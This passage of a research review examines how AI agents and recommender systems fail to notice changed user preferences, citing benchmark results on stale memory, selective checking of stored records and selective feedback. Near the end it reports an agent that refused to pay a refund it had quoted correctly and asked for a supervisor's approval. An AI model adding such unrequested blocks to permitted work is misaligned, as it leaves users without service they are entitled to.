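| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Propagated | 69% | 14% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Direct | 76% | 4% | 39% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Propagated | 42% | 3.5% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | Direct | 35% | 2% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 | Propagated | 9% | 2% | 17% |

Averaged over all six settings, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.2%, Qwen3.5-27B 31.3% and GPT-5.4 15.7%.

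To pass the first question, a model only has to recognise that the old belief may no longer be valid. That kind of doubt would make an agent ask the user. But an agent that is sure about the 7 a.m. train has no reason to consider whether its belief is out of date. On ordinary requests like "Book my train for tomorrow", the best model adapted to a propagated change only 55% of the time.

The false-premise scores are the most striking, but they may matter less in practice because the questions come from an imaginary third person who missed the later message. A user with her leg in a cast is unlikely to ask for a cycling route to work tomorrow. She might still make a false-premise request out of habit, though, such as "book my usual train."

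A language model graded the answers. It agreed with human graders on 95.8% of a sample of 240, and its mistakes were mostly from being too strict. On ordinary requests, it rejected about one in six of the answers that people had accepted, so the true scores on those requests are probably a little higher.

Chao and colleagues also measured attention, the weight a model gives to one part of the text while processing another, in two Qwen models. While processing the session with the later message, the models gave the earlier session little more weight than they gave an unrelated session next to it. This suggests that they didn't connect the two messages when they read the second one, and had to do so when asked a question. Attention is only a rough guide to what a model computes, and the samples were small. But if the finding is right, a passing remark about a nursery would not by itself lower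 a model's confidence in the train.

The original results are from models released by March 2026, and more recent scores come from different setups. Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, ran all 400 scenarios with Claude Sonnet 5, which read only a short selection from each history. It scored 39.5% overall, and on ordinary requests it scored 63.5% for direct conflicts and 49% for propagated ones. The search that chose the selections caused many of these failures, because it found both the old and the new message in only 58% of cases.

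*TRACE* (2026) reports much higher scores for a Gemini model on the propagated conflicts. In two of the three groups of scenarios, it scored 90–91% with a memory method that tracks which entries are still valid, and 70–78% with a static memory. These scores aren't directly comparable with the original ones, but they suggest that the right memory design can overcome much of the difficulty. CUPMem, a prototype by Chao and colleagues that marks old entries as outdated when new evidence arrives, had already raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%.

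### When memory contains both the old and the new

Most of the other memory systems that Chao and colleagues tested helped little. They examined the best one, LightMem, to find out why.

When new evidence arrived, LightMem looked up the three most closely related entries in its memory. These included the outdated entry in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those outdated entries for an update. It therefore marked the outdated entry in about 2% of all cases. In the rest, the old entry stayed in memory unchanged.

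Both entries were then candidates for retrieval whenever a question came in. For questions that asked outright about the old belief, the system included the new evidence among the 20 entries it retrieved 77.5% of the time, but ranked it first only 5% of the time. It ranked the old evidence first 88% of the time. Even when the system retrieved the new evidence, it failed 56% of the outright questions, 79% of the ordinary requests and 99% of the requests with a false premise. One user, for example, had moved from Seattle to Austin. The system correctly said that he had moved when asked where he lived, but when asked for neighbourhood resources in Seattle, it retrieved the old entry first and gave Seattle advice.

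Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, reach a different conclusion about STALE. They sorted the errors on STALE and three other memory tests by whether the retrieved entries contained enough evidence for the right answer. Depending on the test, 47–66% of all answers were wrong and lacked that evidence, while only 6–14% were wrong despite having it. In the LightMem analysis, by contrast, about 58% of all answers were wrong even though the system had retrieved the new evidence. Differences between the memory systems or a stricter standard for what counts as enough evidence could explain this. The disagreement matters because better retrieval would fix only the errors caused by missing evidence.

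Xiang and colleagues' test shows that the second kind can be common. One of its tasks concerns preferences that a user has updated, reversed or replaced. With the small model Qwen3-8B, the memory system A-Mem retrieved both the old and the new preference in 98.6% of cases and answered correctly in only 24%. Another system, Mem0, was right 53% of the time when it retrieved only the new preference and 26% when it retrieved both.

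Part of the problem is that Qwen3-8B is a small model. When the models read the whole dialogue instead of retrieved entries, it answered 28% of these questions correctly, and the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 78%. The form of the evidence also seems to matter. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Qwen3-8B never chose the outdated value when a short, tidy prompt contained both values.

Prompting a model to doubt itself doesn't seem to help. When Xiang and colleagues followed DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answers with "Are you sure?", its accuracy on changed preferences fell in every setup they tested. The question adds no information about the user, and the model is still working from the same misleading entries.

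### Life events in six months of conversation

HorizonBench, by Li and colleagues, tests the same ability on preferences that change after events in a user's life. Real chat logs don't record when or why someone's preferences changed, so the benchmark uses simulated users. A program first sets a user's preferences at each point over six months, and a language model then writes conversations to match.

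Each life event has a 15% chance of changing the user's preferences, a rate based on the study of 160 people. Each change affects two to five related preferences. The user mentions the event in a short conversation but doesn't state the new preferences. Later conversations follow the new preferences and may reveal them. The test has 360 users, each with a history about as long as a 400-page book, and 4,245 multiple-choice questions.

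In one example, a restaurant owner going through a break-up tells the assistant that stories and imagery comfort her. Over the next two months, several events change the kind of support she wants. The day before a public debate about her neighbourhood, she asks for "a confidence jolt", and the model must choose among five replies. One tells an uplifting story, which suits her old preference, and another gives three steps for the next day, which suits her new one. The other three suit preferences she has never had.

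People can infer most of the preference changes, such as a new taste for step-by-step plans, from what the user says about events in their life. Li and colleagues checked this on 60 questions by showing three people the old preference and what the user had said about the event. The majority chose the intended new preference on 87% of the questions, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. These people had an easier task than the models, since they knew which preference to think about and didn't have to read six months of chat.

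The best of the 25 models in the main comparison, Claude Opus 4.5, chose the right reply 52.8% of the time. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Models can score below chance because Li and colleagues removed every question that any of five models could answer without the history, which left 9.4% of the original questions. In those, the reply that looks best at first sight is usually wrong.

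A model's choice of wrong answers is better evidence that it is relying on an old preference than a low score alone, which could have other causes. Each question about a changed preference has four wrong replies, one of which suits the old preference, so that reply would account for 25% of errors if they were spread evenly. It accounted for 29.2% on average, and for more than 25% in all 25 models. Every model also did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones.

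These effects are consistent across models but small. The average model was right on 25.1% of changed preferences and 27.9% of unchanged ones, so most of its errors were unrelated to change. The extra four percentage points of errors that matched the old preference amount to about three more such answers per 100 questions. This excess came mostly from histories written by o3, one of three language models used to write them. In o3's histories, 38.2% of errors matched the old preference, compared with 25.7% in Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 24.6% in Gemini 3 Flash's.

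The strict filter may make the effect look smaller than it is. On questions that had passed a looser filter, accuracy was higher and 54.3% of errors matched the old preference. Forgetting isn't a good explanation, because 47.7% of errors matched the old preference on shorter histories in which the user had expressed the preference within the last two weeks.

### One sentence that states the change

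The strongest evidence that models fail to infer the change comes from a smaller experiment on 200 of the questions, with two newer models. Li and colleagues kept only the conversations in each history that expressed the old preference, mentioned the life event, or later expressed the new preference, if any did. This cut the typical history from about 163,000 tokens to about 5,000. In another version, they added one sentence in which the user stated the change.

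| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help, so the models' problem wasn't just failing to find the evidence. The added sentence helped both models. A paraphrase that never named the new preference worked almost as well, so the models weren't just matching words in the sentence to words in a reply.

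The sentence helped most on the 109 questions where the life event was the only evidence of the change. On these, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 20.2% to 46.8% and Gemini 4 Argon's from 51.4% to 63.3%. The train example is this kind of case, since the user mentions the nursery but not a later train.

GPT-6 Astra got about half the questions wrong even after reading the change in plain words. Some of these errors may occur because the replies don't express the preference clearly. When the two models had to name the preference expressed in a single reply, they were right about 82% of the time. The remaining errors seem to occur because the model fails to apply a preference it has just read.

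Gemini 4 Argon did much better than GPT-6 Astra throughout. It scored 63.5% with the full histories, which is higher than the best score in the main comparison, though on a smaller sample. On the 42 questions where all three people agreed on the intended preference, it scored 76.2% with the full history, while GPT-6 Astra scored 33.3%. So at least one recent model can often make this kind of inference when people find the answer clear.

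### Why similarity search misses the life event

An assistant usually can't reread everything a user has ever said before each booking. It searches its memory for text that resembles the request. BM25, a standard method, scores each passage by the words it shares with the request and gives rare words more weight. Dense retrieval converts the request and each passage into lists of numbers, called vectors, which represent their meaning. If $q$ is the vector for the request and $d$ the vector for a passage, a common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them,

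$$\text{sim}(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert\, \lVert d \rVert}.$$

Both methods work well when the useful passage is about the same thing as the request. For "Book my train for tomorrow", they would score "prefers the 7 a.m. train" and every old message about trains highly. A message about packed lunches and a nursery would score low because it doesn't mention trains. It is connected to the request by a fact about the user's morning that neither message states. The search is therefore likely to return the outdated preference without the evidence against it.

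Li and colleagues' program records which conversation contains each life event, so they could measure how often retrieval found it. BM25 retrieved that conversation for 18.5% of the questions about changed preferences, less than the 22.1% expected from picking the same number of passages at random.

Replacing the full history with search results lowered accuracy for all five models tested. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 52.1% to between 40% and 43%, depending on the method. The share of errors that matched the old preference rose from about 30% to between 37% and 47%. A model that sees only the outdated entry can hardly avoid following it. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, small Qwen3 models acted on an outdated value in 92–100% of cases when the prompt contained nothing more current.

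Li and colleagues also had models take notes as they read, before seeing the user's question, and told them to record any preference that had changed and why. On the same 200 questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 21.5% and Gemini 4 Argon 42.0%, both worse than when they read the conversations directly. A model that doesn't realise a preference has changed can't write the change down, and its notes leave out details that might have helped it later.

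A memory system that handles a change correctly may still lose it later. In *DynamicMem* (2026), four systems answered 85–89% of questions correctly soon after a preference changed. As later conversations accumulated, A-Mem fell to 39%, SimpleMem to 47%, and the other two to 59% and 63%. SimpleMem also lost a preference that a user had mentioned only once, in an email saying he liked in-depth white papers. As records about workshops and cooking increased, they eventually pushed that email out of the search results. A passing remark about a nursery could disappear in the same way.

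A search can do better if it doesn't start from the request. Sun and He reserve some search results for messages that sound like news about the user's life, whatever the current question is. For each of these, the system searches earlier messages for a statement that the news might have overturned. With some smaller changes, this raised the share of cases in which the system found both messages from 12.5% to 70.8% on the scenarios they used for development. Across all of STALE, it found both in 58% of cases.

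### Updated memory, unchanged behaviour

Even if the assistant finds the remark, infers the change and records that the user no longer wants the 7 a.m. train, it may still book that train. Sun and He tested this on 120 HorizonBench questions, using a memory that explicitly listed each change with the old and new preferences. The system's first drafts suited the current preference 31% of the time and the old one 29%.

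Their explanation is that a response can depend on an outdated belief without stating it. "Your ticket for tomorrow is booked" contains no claim about what the user prefers, so a fact-checker checking each sentence would find no error. They had GPT-5.5 look for outdated assumptions in draft answers to STALE questions. It found 88% of them when the question asked directly about the old belief and all of them when the question had a false premise, but only 38% in answers to ordinary requests. Giving it examples or telling it to reason step by step lowered the 38% to 13%.

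So they added a check in the other direction. It lists what has changed about the user and tests whether the draft fits each change, even if the draft never mentions it. With this and their other checks, Claude Sonnet 5's score on STALE rose from 39.5% to 73.6%. But the full system also rewrote 80% of the responses in a set of cases where nothing conflicted, mostly by adding a question to the user. A version that corrected drafts without adding questions rewrote only 3% of those responses and scored 72.3% on STALE. The questions therefore added only 1.3 points on STALE, where every scenario contains a clue to the change. They might help more when there is no clue.

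Two studies of models' internal states also suggest that an assistant could hold the right information about the nursery and still act on the old habit, though neither study involved stored preferences. *Lost with a Map* (2026) examined dialogues in which a user changes a detail of a request, and found that the old and new values can both remain readable in the model's internal state after the change. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), agents moved around a simple grid, and the information they needed was often present internally even when they acted badly. Editing an agent's written reasoning strongly changed its choices, while editing an internal representation linked to its decisiveness had much less effect.

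### When the model is free to ask

STALE and HorizonBench measure how often models fail to infer a change, not how often they would fail to ask about one. In HorizonBench, the model must choose one of five replies and can't check with the user. When *CAPTURE* tested its system on HorizonBench, it had to replace the system's option to clarify with one that set the doubtful information aside. In STALE, the grader fails overly vague answers to ordinary requests, so a reply that only asked "Are you still cycling?" could fail. A model might therefore do badly on both tests and still be unsure enough to ask a real user.

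The simulated users also differ from real ones. Each STALE scenario contains a single clue, whereas a real parent would probably mention the nursery repeatedly, which should make the change easier to notice. But people often change gradually, without any single remark that reveals the change.

Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, come closer to testing whether models ask. They simulated conversations with 250 users in five languages and had eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, give open-ended replies. At each point, the user's preference was established, uncertain or revised. For example, a user says she likes savoury food (established), later mentions bakeries she has been trying (uncertain), and some time after that says she now likes sweet things (revised). A model could act on the old preference, ask for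 more information, check whether the preference still held, offer several options or adopt the new preference.

People who compared replies in such conversations chose one that acted on the old preference only 8.5% of the time when the preference was uncertain and 6.2% after the user had revised it. But the models mainly acted on the old preference in 59% of replies under uncertainty and 52% after a revision. They mainly asked for information in only 18% and 21%. These figures count only the main approach of each reply, so a reply that acted on the old preference and ended with a question still counts as acting on it.

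The models picked suitable replies more often than they wrote them. Given four ready-made replies, two of them suitable, they picked a suitable one 82% of the time under uncertainty and 84% after a revision. When they wrote their own, their replies were suitable 37% and 48% of the time. GPT-5.4 did best, writing a suitable reply in 62% of uncertain cases and 68% of revised ones. When told which approach to take, the models followed it 95% of the time. Giving them an accurate record of the user's preferences did not reliably close the gap between picking and writing suitable replies.

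## Which stored beliefs agents choose to verify

An assistant that misses the clue about the nursery could still discover its mistake, for example by checking the user's calendar or asking her. But it can't check everything it remembers before every task, so it has to choose which memories to check. In experiments in 2026, language models mostly checked the memories that supported what they already planned to do. They tended to skip memories that ruled out other options, even when those memories were out of date.

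### Six memories and two checks

In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) had models act as an agent responsible for growth at a fictional software company. The agent inherits six one-line memories from earlier sessions, each with a date and a link to an archived source record. One is advice not to reuse a discount that brought in 31% more new accounts, because renewals then fell by 12 points. Each episode has three steps.

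1. On day 76, a competitor is undercutting the company and fewer new customers are finishing the set-up process. The agent picks up to two memories to check and names the action it intends to take.
2. The archive returns the source records for those memories. If a newer record has replaced one of them, the archive returns both and marks the older one as superseded.
3. On day 79, the competitor cuts its prices again. The agent has no checks left and must choose one of five actions.

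In half of the episodes, a record from day 68 withdraws the advice against the discount. The reported fall in renewals was a mistake in the analysis, and the company now approves the discount as a response to price competition. But the memory still contains the old advice, so the agent can learn of the change only by checking that memory. Nakayashiki also ran a version in which the memory mentioned the discount's benefits and left out the advice against it.

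The primary run had 1,800 episodes with six models, three from the Claude family and three versions of GPT-5.6. The models checked the discount memory in 20.1% of the episodes where it contained the constraint and in 66.9% of those where it didn't. Choosing two of the six memories at random would have included it 33% of the time. The models used both of their checks in every episode, so they weren't reluctant to check in general.

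When the constraint was out of date, the models still followed it in 77.3% of episodes. The figure was 74.7% both in a second run with new wording and in a purchasing scenario where a cheap supplier had fixed its late deliveries. Models varied a lot in how often they checked the outdated constraint. In the primary run, Claude Opus 5 never checked it and Claude Sonnet 5 checked it in 76% of episodes, though Sonnet 5's rate was only 36% in a later run.

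Nakayashiki then measured how much the choice of checks mattered. In some episodes, the archive replaced one of the agent's two choices with the discount memory. Decisions that agreed with the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150, an increase of 74 percentage points. With ten other models, agreement rose by 62 points. When the constraint still held, the same substitution changed decisions by less than one point. In a later run, substituting an irrelevant record raised agreement by 7 points, which could be chance.

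An assistant couldn't use this method, because it depends on knowing which memory is out of date, as the experimenter did. The result shows how much the models lost by checking the wrong memories.

### Why the models skipped the constraint

When models in the primary run chose to check the outdated constraint, they followed the new record in all 32 cases, so the problem wasn't that they stuck to their memories after reading a correction. They made the decision the new record supported in only 2 of the 118 cases where they didn't check.

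They didn't avoid the constraint altogether either. Another experiment varied the number of checks.

| Checks allowed | Share of episodes in which models checked the constraint | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% |

With four checks, the models chose the constraint more often than chance, and forcing them to check it improved decisions by only 11 points. They seem to have considered it worth checking, but less so than two or three of the other memories. Allowing more checks may not be practical, because four checks covered two-thirds of this small store, and an assistant with 40 stored preferences would need to ask roughly 27 questions to cover the same share.

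To test whether the models needed a sign that something had changed, Nakayashiki added the date of the latest source record to every memory. Three of the six memories, including the discount memory, had a newer source record. Where the constraint was out of date, models checked it in 15.3% of episodes, down from 19.3%, a difference within the margin of error. Checks of one of the other two memories with newer records rose from 61% to 77%. Under the rules set in advance, this result was inconclusive. The instructions also told models that the archive would return the original record, so some may not have expected to see a newer one. A date can show only that a source has changed, so the models had to guess whether the change mattered.

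Telling the models what kind of memory to check worked much better. In this test, the store held three constraints, one of them out of date, and an added sentence told the agent to prefer memories that state a limit on one of its options. With two checks, the models checked the outdated constraint in 10% of episodes without the sentence and 99.7% with it. Where that constraint no longer held, decisions that agreed with the current record rose from 16 of 150 to all 150. A similar sentence telling the models to prefer the oldest memories had no effect.

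The rule is less precise than those figures suggest. With a single check, the models picked the outdated constraint 44% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the three constraints at random. The rate was 12% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The outdated constraint happened to concern the action that the competitor's price cut made attractive. In other situations, the same rule could use up the checks on constraints that are still true.

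### How the agent's plan directs its checks

A follow-up paper, *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (Nakayashiki, 2026), suggests that the agent's plan is an important part of the explanation. The agent could make only one check, and the discount memory mentioned only benefits. The prompt described two plans, one to offer the discount and one to simplify the set-up process, and a one-character field indicated which was active. The models checked the discount memory in 88% of episodes when the discount plan was active, 10% when the set-up plan was active, and 64% when neither was active.

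So a plan can lead a model to neglect a memory even if the memory contains no warning. In the first study, when the memory contained outdated advice against offering the discount, no model initially planned to offer the discount. The constraint may lead the model to drop the discount from its plan, leaving it little reason to check a memory that the plan doesn't use, although Nakayashiki doesn't claim to have isolated the cause. If this is right, an outdated constraint could last a long time, because following it keeps the agent from seeing evidence against it.

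Telling a model which record to check doesn't always get it to check that record. In another experiment, six models had one check to use. They used it on the memory behind the active plan 88.3% of the time and on the discount memory 1.7% of the time. Adding a field that gave the discount memory's identifier as the priority raised the rate for that memory to 56.2%. Replacing the identifier with a reason, that the record could overturn an option the agent wasn't planning to take, raised it to 91.2%. But on nine other models, the reason had no clear advantage over the identifier.

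Claude Opus 5 ignored the identifier in all 40 episodes and followed the reason in all 40, but it complied in only 2 when the field contained the reason followed by the identifier. Adding a line saying that the operator had set the field restored compliance. In a test that continued to the final decision, the reason reduced the number of episodes in which Claude Fable 5.1 checked the discount memory from 12 of 25 to 2, and its decisions where the record had changed got worse by 32 points. A designer would therefore have to test such an instruction on each model.

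### A comparison with human reasoning

Nakayashiki notes that the pattern in the first study is consistent with the positive-test strategy, a human habit of testing an idea on cases where it should hold. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and hear each time that the set fits. But the rule was any three increasing numbers, and finding that out requires trying a set that the guess excludes, such as 1, 2, 10.

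Positive tests fail here because the true rule is broader than the guess. An outdated constraint is similar, because more options are acceptable than the agent believes. If the agent checks only the memories behind its current plan, it can find out that the plan is bad but not that an option it ruled out is now good.

The comparison with Wason's participants is only an analogy. They were testing a guess, whereas the models were choosing which sources to reread, and similar behaviour can have different causes. The psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that positive testing is often a sensible strategy for people, so the comparison doesn't show that the models were unreasonable.

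### When a check is worth its cost

Like a question, a check is useful only if the result could change what the agent does. Suppose an agent has two memories, one supporting its current plan and one ruling out an alternative, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. Discovering an error would save 3 units in the first case and gain 8 in the second. The expected value of checking is therefore 0.3 units for the first memory and 0.8 for the second, so an agent that can make only one check should check the memory ruling out the alternative.

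It isn't clear that the models in Nakayashiki's study should have made this choice. They had to pick their checks on day 76, before the second price cut made the discount more attractive. If the stakes had been reversed, checking the current plan would have been right. But an agent that habitually checks only the memories behind its plan will miss cases like this one, whatever the stakes.

Wang and colleagues, who also estimate the chance that a memory is wrong, show how the right choice depends on the action. Their example is a shipping address that an agent stored sixty days ago. It might reasonably use the address unchecked for routine documents but confirm it before sending something valuable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the address is out of date, a check costs 1 unit and is right 90% of the time, and not sending the parcel costs 5 units. If $p$ is the chance that the address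 is wrong and $r$ is the reliability of the check, the chance that it is still wrong after a check confirms it is

$$\frac{p(1-r)}{(1-p)r + p(1-r)} = \frac{0.01}{0.82} \approx 1.2\%.$$

With these numbers, the right action for the same memory depends on how large the loss would be if the parcel went missing. The agent should send the parcel without checking if the loss would be less than about 21 units, and check first if it would be between 21 and 310. Above 310, it shouldn't send the parcel at all, because the risk remaining after a successful check is too great.

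Wang and colleagues built a system that makes such calculations before each action and tested it on simulated tasks with outdated memories. It spent 34% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information, and neither approved a harmful action on the study's main measure. But both were very cautious, with the new system allowing 44% of actions and the fixed policy 39%.

Like the decision to ask, the choice of which memories to verify depends on how likely the agent thinks each one is to be wrong. An assistant that is 98% sure about the 7 a.m. train would use its checks on other memories.

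### From business records to a user's preferences

Nakayashiki's scenarios are constructed, and the memories in them are business records. The studies don't measure how often such records go out of date in real use, and the same author ran all the replications. Applying the results to preferences is an inference, because a user's change of mind may leave no record to check, while a company's archive may document the change.

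The results also don't predict that an assistant would fail to check the 7 a.m. train preference in particular. The stored belief "Prefers the 7 a.m. train" supports the plan to book that train, so an assistant given a fixed number of checks might well use one on it. Usually, though, nobody tells the assistant to check anything, and it books the train without asking because it is confident.

The preferences most at risk would be those that exclude something, such as "never book the coach" or "no hotels outside the centre". Illingworth's instruction to bring him only peer-reviewed work was one of these. A user can notice when an agent books the wrong train, but if it always excludes the coach, she may never learn that the coach has become faster.

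Existing tests with changing preferences don't isolate how agents choose what to check. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) includes 56 simulated users with more than 2,000 preferences, some of which appear, lapse or shift between tasks. Agents must detect these changes in conversations and in browsing and order records, then apply them when arranging deliveries, outings and travel. The benchmark measures how well agents complete the tasks, and its tests of initiative concern missing information. A version that limited the number of questions per task could show whether agents neglect preferences that rule things out.

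### Checking a source or asking the user

An agent that doubts a memory also has to decide where to check it. It can check a restaurant's opening hours on a website, but it has to ask the user whether she still likes the restaurant. *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (Li, Yao and Zheng, 2026) tests this decision with the Memory-Clarification Boundary benchmark. Each item gives the model something it might remember and a later situation where it could use that information, and the model chooses one of four actions.

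| Action | When it is right | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Persist | The information should last | A user always prefers dark mode, and the agent is setting up a new workspace |
| Use once | The information applied to one task or period | A user wanted a certain citation style for one report |
| Verify | An outside source can settle the matter | A restaurant was open one evening, and a user wants to go next month |
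| Clarify | Only the user can settle it | A user says "make it like last time", and several past documents fit |

The main test has 70 items. Li and colleagues ran four models with three prompts each, for 12 conditions, and measured recall, which is how often a model chose an action when the case called for it. In all 12, recall was higher for checking a source than for asking the user. With the simplest prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to check a source in 89% of the cases that called for it and to ask the user in 50%. For the small model Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 67% and 0%.

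This is weak evidence of a general reluctance to ask. Only 12 items called for asking the user and 18 for checking a source. The difference was statistically significant in just three conditions, none of them with a Claude model, and the two kinds of item may differ in difficulty. Some models also chose to check a source too readily. With the simplest prompt, fewer than half of Claude Haiku 4.5's decisions to check a source were right, so part of its high recall came from choosing that action often.

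In another version, the models had to call a tool instead of naming an action. Gemma4-E4B, another small model, wrote to memory 41 times, treated the information as single-use 28 times, checked a source once and never asked the user. When it only had to name an action, it correctly chose to ask in 5 of the 12 cases. The two versions had different instructions, so the tools may not explain the difference. But Su and Cardie found a similar gap between recognising that a question is needed and asking it.

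The benchmark's labelling rules cover something close to a stale preference. If a preference has expired and reusing it would have consequences, the right action is to ask the user. But the models' prompts left this rule out, so the scores don't show how well models would follow it.

### When agents ignore a correct fact

Chao and colleagues found on STALE that an agent may retrieve the right information and still not use it. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tests agents on customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. In the hardest tasks, a user gives the agent a fact in one session and changes it in another, and a later task requires the latest version. For example, a customer might agree on one refund amount and later negotiate another.

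A memory that searched past sessions by similarity gave the older model GPT-4.1-mini the latest value in 55 of the hard tasks. The model used it in 30 and failed to use it in the other 25, or 45%. That percentage is probably somewhat too high, because the automatic check looked for the exact value and missed some cases where the agent had written it in another format.

This seems to contradict Nakayashiki's finding that models nearly always followed the new record once they saw it. The difference is probably due to how the models received the information. Nakayashiki's archive marked the old record as superseded, while the memory search returned old and new values together without showing which was current. Agents that received both sometimes used the old value, took an average or asked the user. Asking would be reasonable when records conflict, but the measure counts it as ignoring the fact.

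Memory systems that overwrite old values avoided much of this problem. On the hard tasks, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded 35–70% of the time with the similarity search, depending on the domain, and 75–100% with a store that replaced each fact when it changed. Combining the two worked less well than the store alone because the search retrieved the old values again. The newer Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 75% of the hard customer-support tasks with the search and all of them with the store.

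Mishra and Mishra also measured stale-memory harm, the drop in success when they deliberately added outdated records to memory. At the higher of the two rates they tried, 30%, the combined memory's success on customer-support tasks fell by 25 points, the only statistically significant drop. With the store alone, success fell by 20 points, which could be due to chance given the number of comparisons.

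Some agents fail these tasks because they are careful. When Claude Opus 4.8 had the full record of past sessions, it completed 75% of the hard customer-support tasks, while the three models in the main comparison completed all of them. In its transcripts, it quoted the right refund amount but declined to pay it and asked for a supervisor's approval, because the only evidence for the new amount was the customer's word and its own earlier messages. This counts as a failure on the test, though a shop might prefer it.

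## How recommender systems read acceptance as confirmation

An assistant that neither asks about a stored preference nor checks it can still learn from how the user responds to its actions, such as whether she takes the 7 a.m. train or cancels it. Recommender systems, which choose the videos, films or products people are shown, learn mostly from reactions like these. They get far more of them than a booking assistant does, but still have trouble determining whether people want what they accept.

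### Feedback only on what the system shows

A recommender repeats the same four steps.

1. It predicts from a person's past behaviour how much she would like each available item.
2. It shows her the items with the highest predictions.
3. She watches or buys some of them and skips the rest.
4. It updates its predictions from her reactions.

The third step yields reactions only to items that the recommender showed, which is why this is called selective feedback. If a recommender wrongly predicts that someone dislikes cookery videos, it shows her none, so she can't prove it wrong. More data of the same kind would not reveal the mistake, just as it would not for a learner that never queries its confident cases.

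A booking assistant has the same problem. If it offers the 7 a.m. train and the user accepts, it learns only that this train was good enough, not whether she would have picked the 8:30 if it had offered both. Her answer to a clarifying question would show what she wants.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a field experiment that interrupted this cycle. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms had 28 celebrities record clips telling viewers to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it ranked these clips higher for a randomly chosen tenth of its users, stopping for each user once they had received one. A typical user gets about 400 videos a day, so the campaign changed at most one in 400 of their recommendations that day.

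Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. Only 18% of the first group received a clip, versus 2% of the second. Even so, during the campaign the first group used the app 14.75% more at night and 2.18% more overall. Their total use stayed about 1% higher for the next six weeks, and their night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

The paper's explanation is that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content. The paper calls routine feedback "self-censoring" because a system that rarely shows a kind of content gets few reactions that could change its recommendations. The clips produced reactions that the system would not otherwise have collected. After the boost ended, users' feeds contained a larger share of related categories, such as games and anime. Viewing of live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't select,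 did not change.

The random assignment makes the increase in use convincing, but the explanation is less certain. Luo and colleagues can't fully rule out that the clips also worked as advertisements for celebrities. They expected the largest shift towards celebrity content among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of it. The estimates fit that pattern, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The experiment also doesn't show that anyone's taste had changed, since selective feedback would preserve an error whether the recommender was wrong from the start or became wrong when tastes changed.

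### What an acceptance is worth

Suppose the user no longer likes early mornings. The 7 a.m. train still gets her to work, so she often takes it rather than change the booking. The early train now makes her worse off by only 1 unit a week, but that adds up to 10 over ten weeks, so the ask threshold is still 0.9.

If she still preferred the 7 a.m. train, she would accept it 95% of the time, because her plans occasionally differ. Now that she would rather travel later, she accepts it 80% of the time. Each acceptance should therefore multiply the odds that the preference holds by

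$$\frac{P(\text{accept} \mid \text{holds})}{P(\text{accept} \mid \text{changed})} = \frac{0.95}{0.80} \approx 1.19.$$

Ten acceptances in a row should multiply the odds by about 5.6. But suppose the assistant's designer expects people to turn down what they no longer want, and assumes an acceptance rate of 20% after a change. Each acceptance then multiplies the odds by 4.75, and ten multiply them by about 5.8 million. The table shows the effect on an assistant that starts with a confidence of 0.58.

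| Acceptance rate after a change | Ten acceptances multiply the odds by | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (correct) | 5.6 | 0.89 |
| 20% (assumed) | 5.8 million | above 0.999999 |

With the correct rate, the assistant would still ask. With the assumed one, it would be practically certain.

Occasional rejections don't correct this. After the change, a typical run of ten bookings contains eight acceptances and two rejections. An assistant that knows the true acceptance rates would cut the odds that the preference is unchanged to about a quarter of what they were. One that assumes a user whose preference has changed would accept only 20% of bookings would multiply those odds by about 1,000, even though it treats each rejection as strong evidence of a change. It therefore becomes more confident in the outdated preference as bookings accumulate.

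Adding a hazard rate doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose an assistant starts with 0.98 confidence, allows for a 2% chance of change each week, and sees the user accept every booking. With the correct acceptance rate, its confidence falls below 0.9 in the ninth week and it asks. If it assumes a rate of 20% instead, its confidence at booking settles at about 0.97 and it never asks.

These percentages are invented, but a designer has to assume some rate. An assistant can't learn the true rate from its own records because they don't show which acceptances came after a preference changed.

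Silence can be even weaker evidence of what a user wants than an acceptance. If the assistant books the train and the user doesn't open the confirmation, she'll be silent whether or not she wants the train, so her silence shouldn't change the estimated odds that she does. Yet at least one of the memory systems that reduce confidence in memories as they age also counts silent acceptance as positive feedback.

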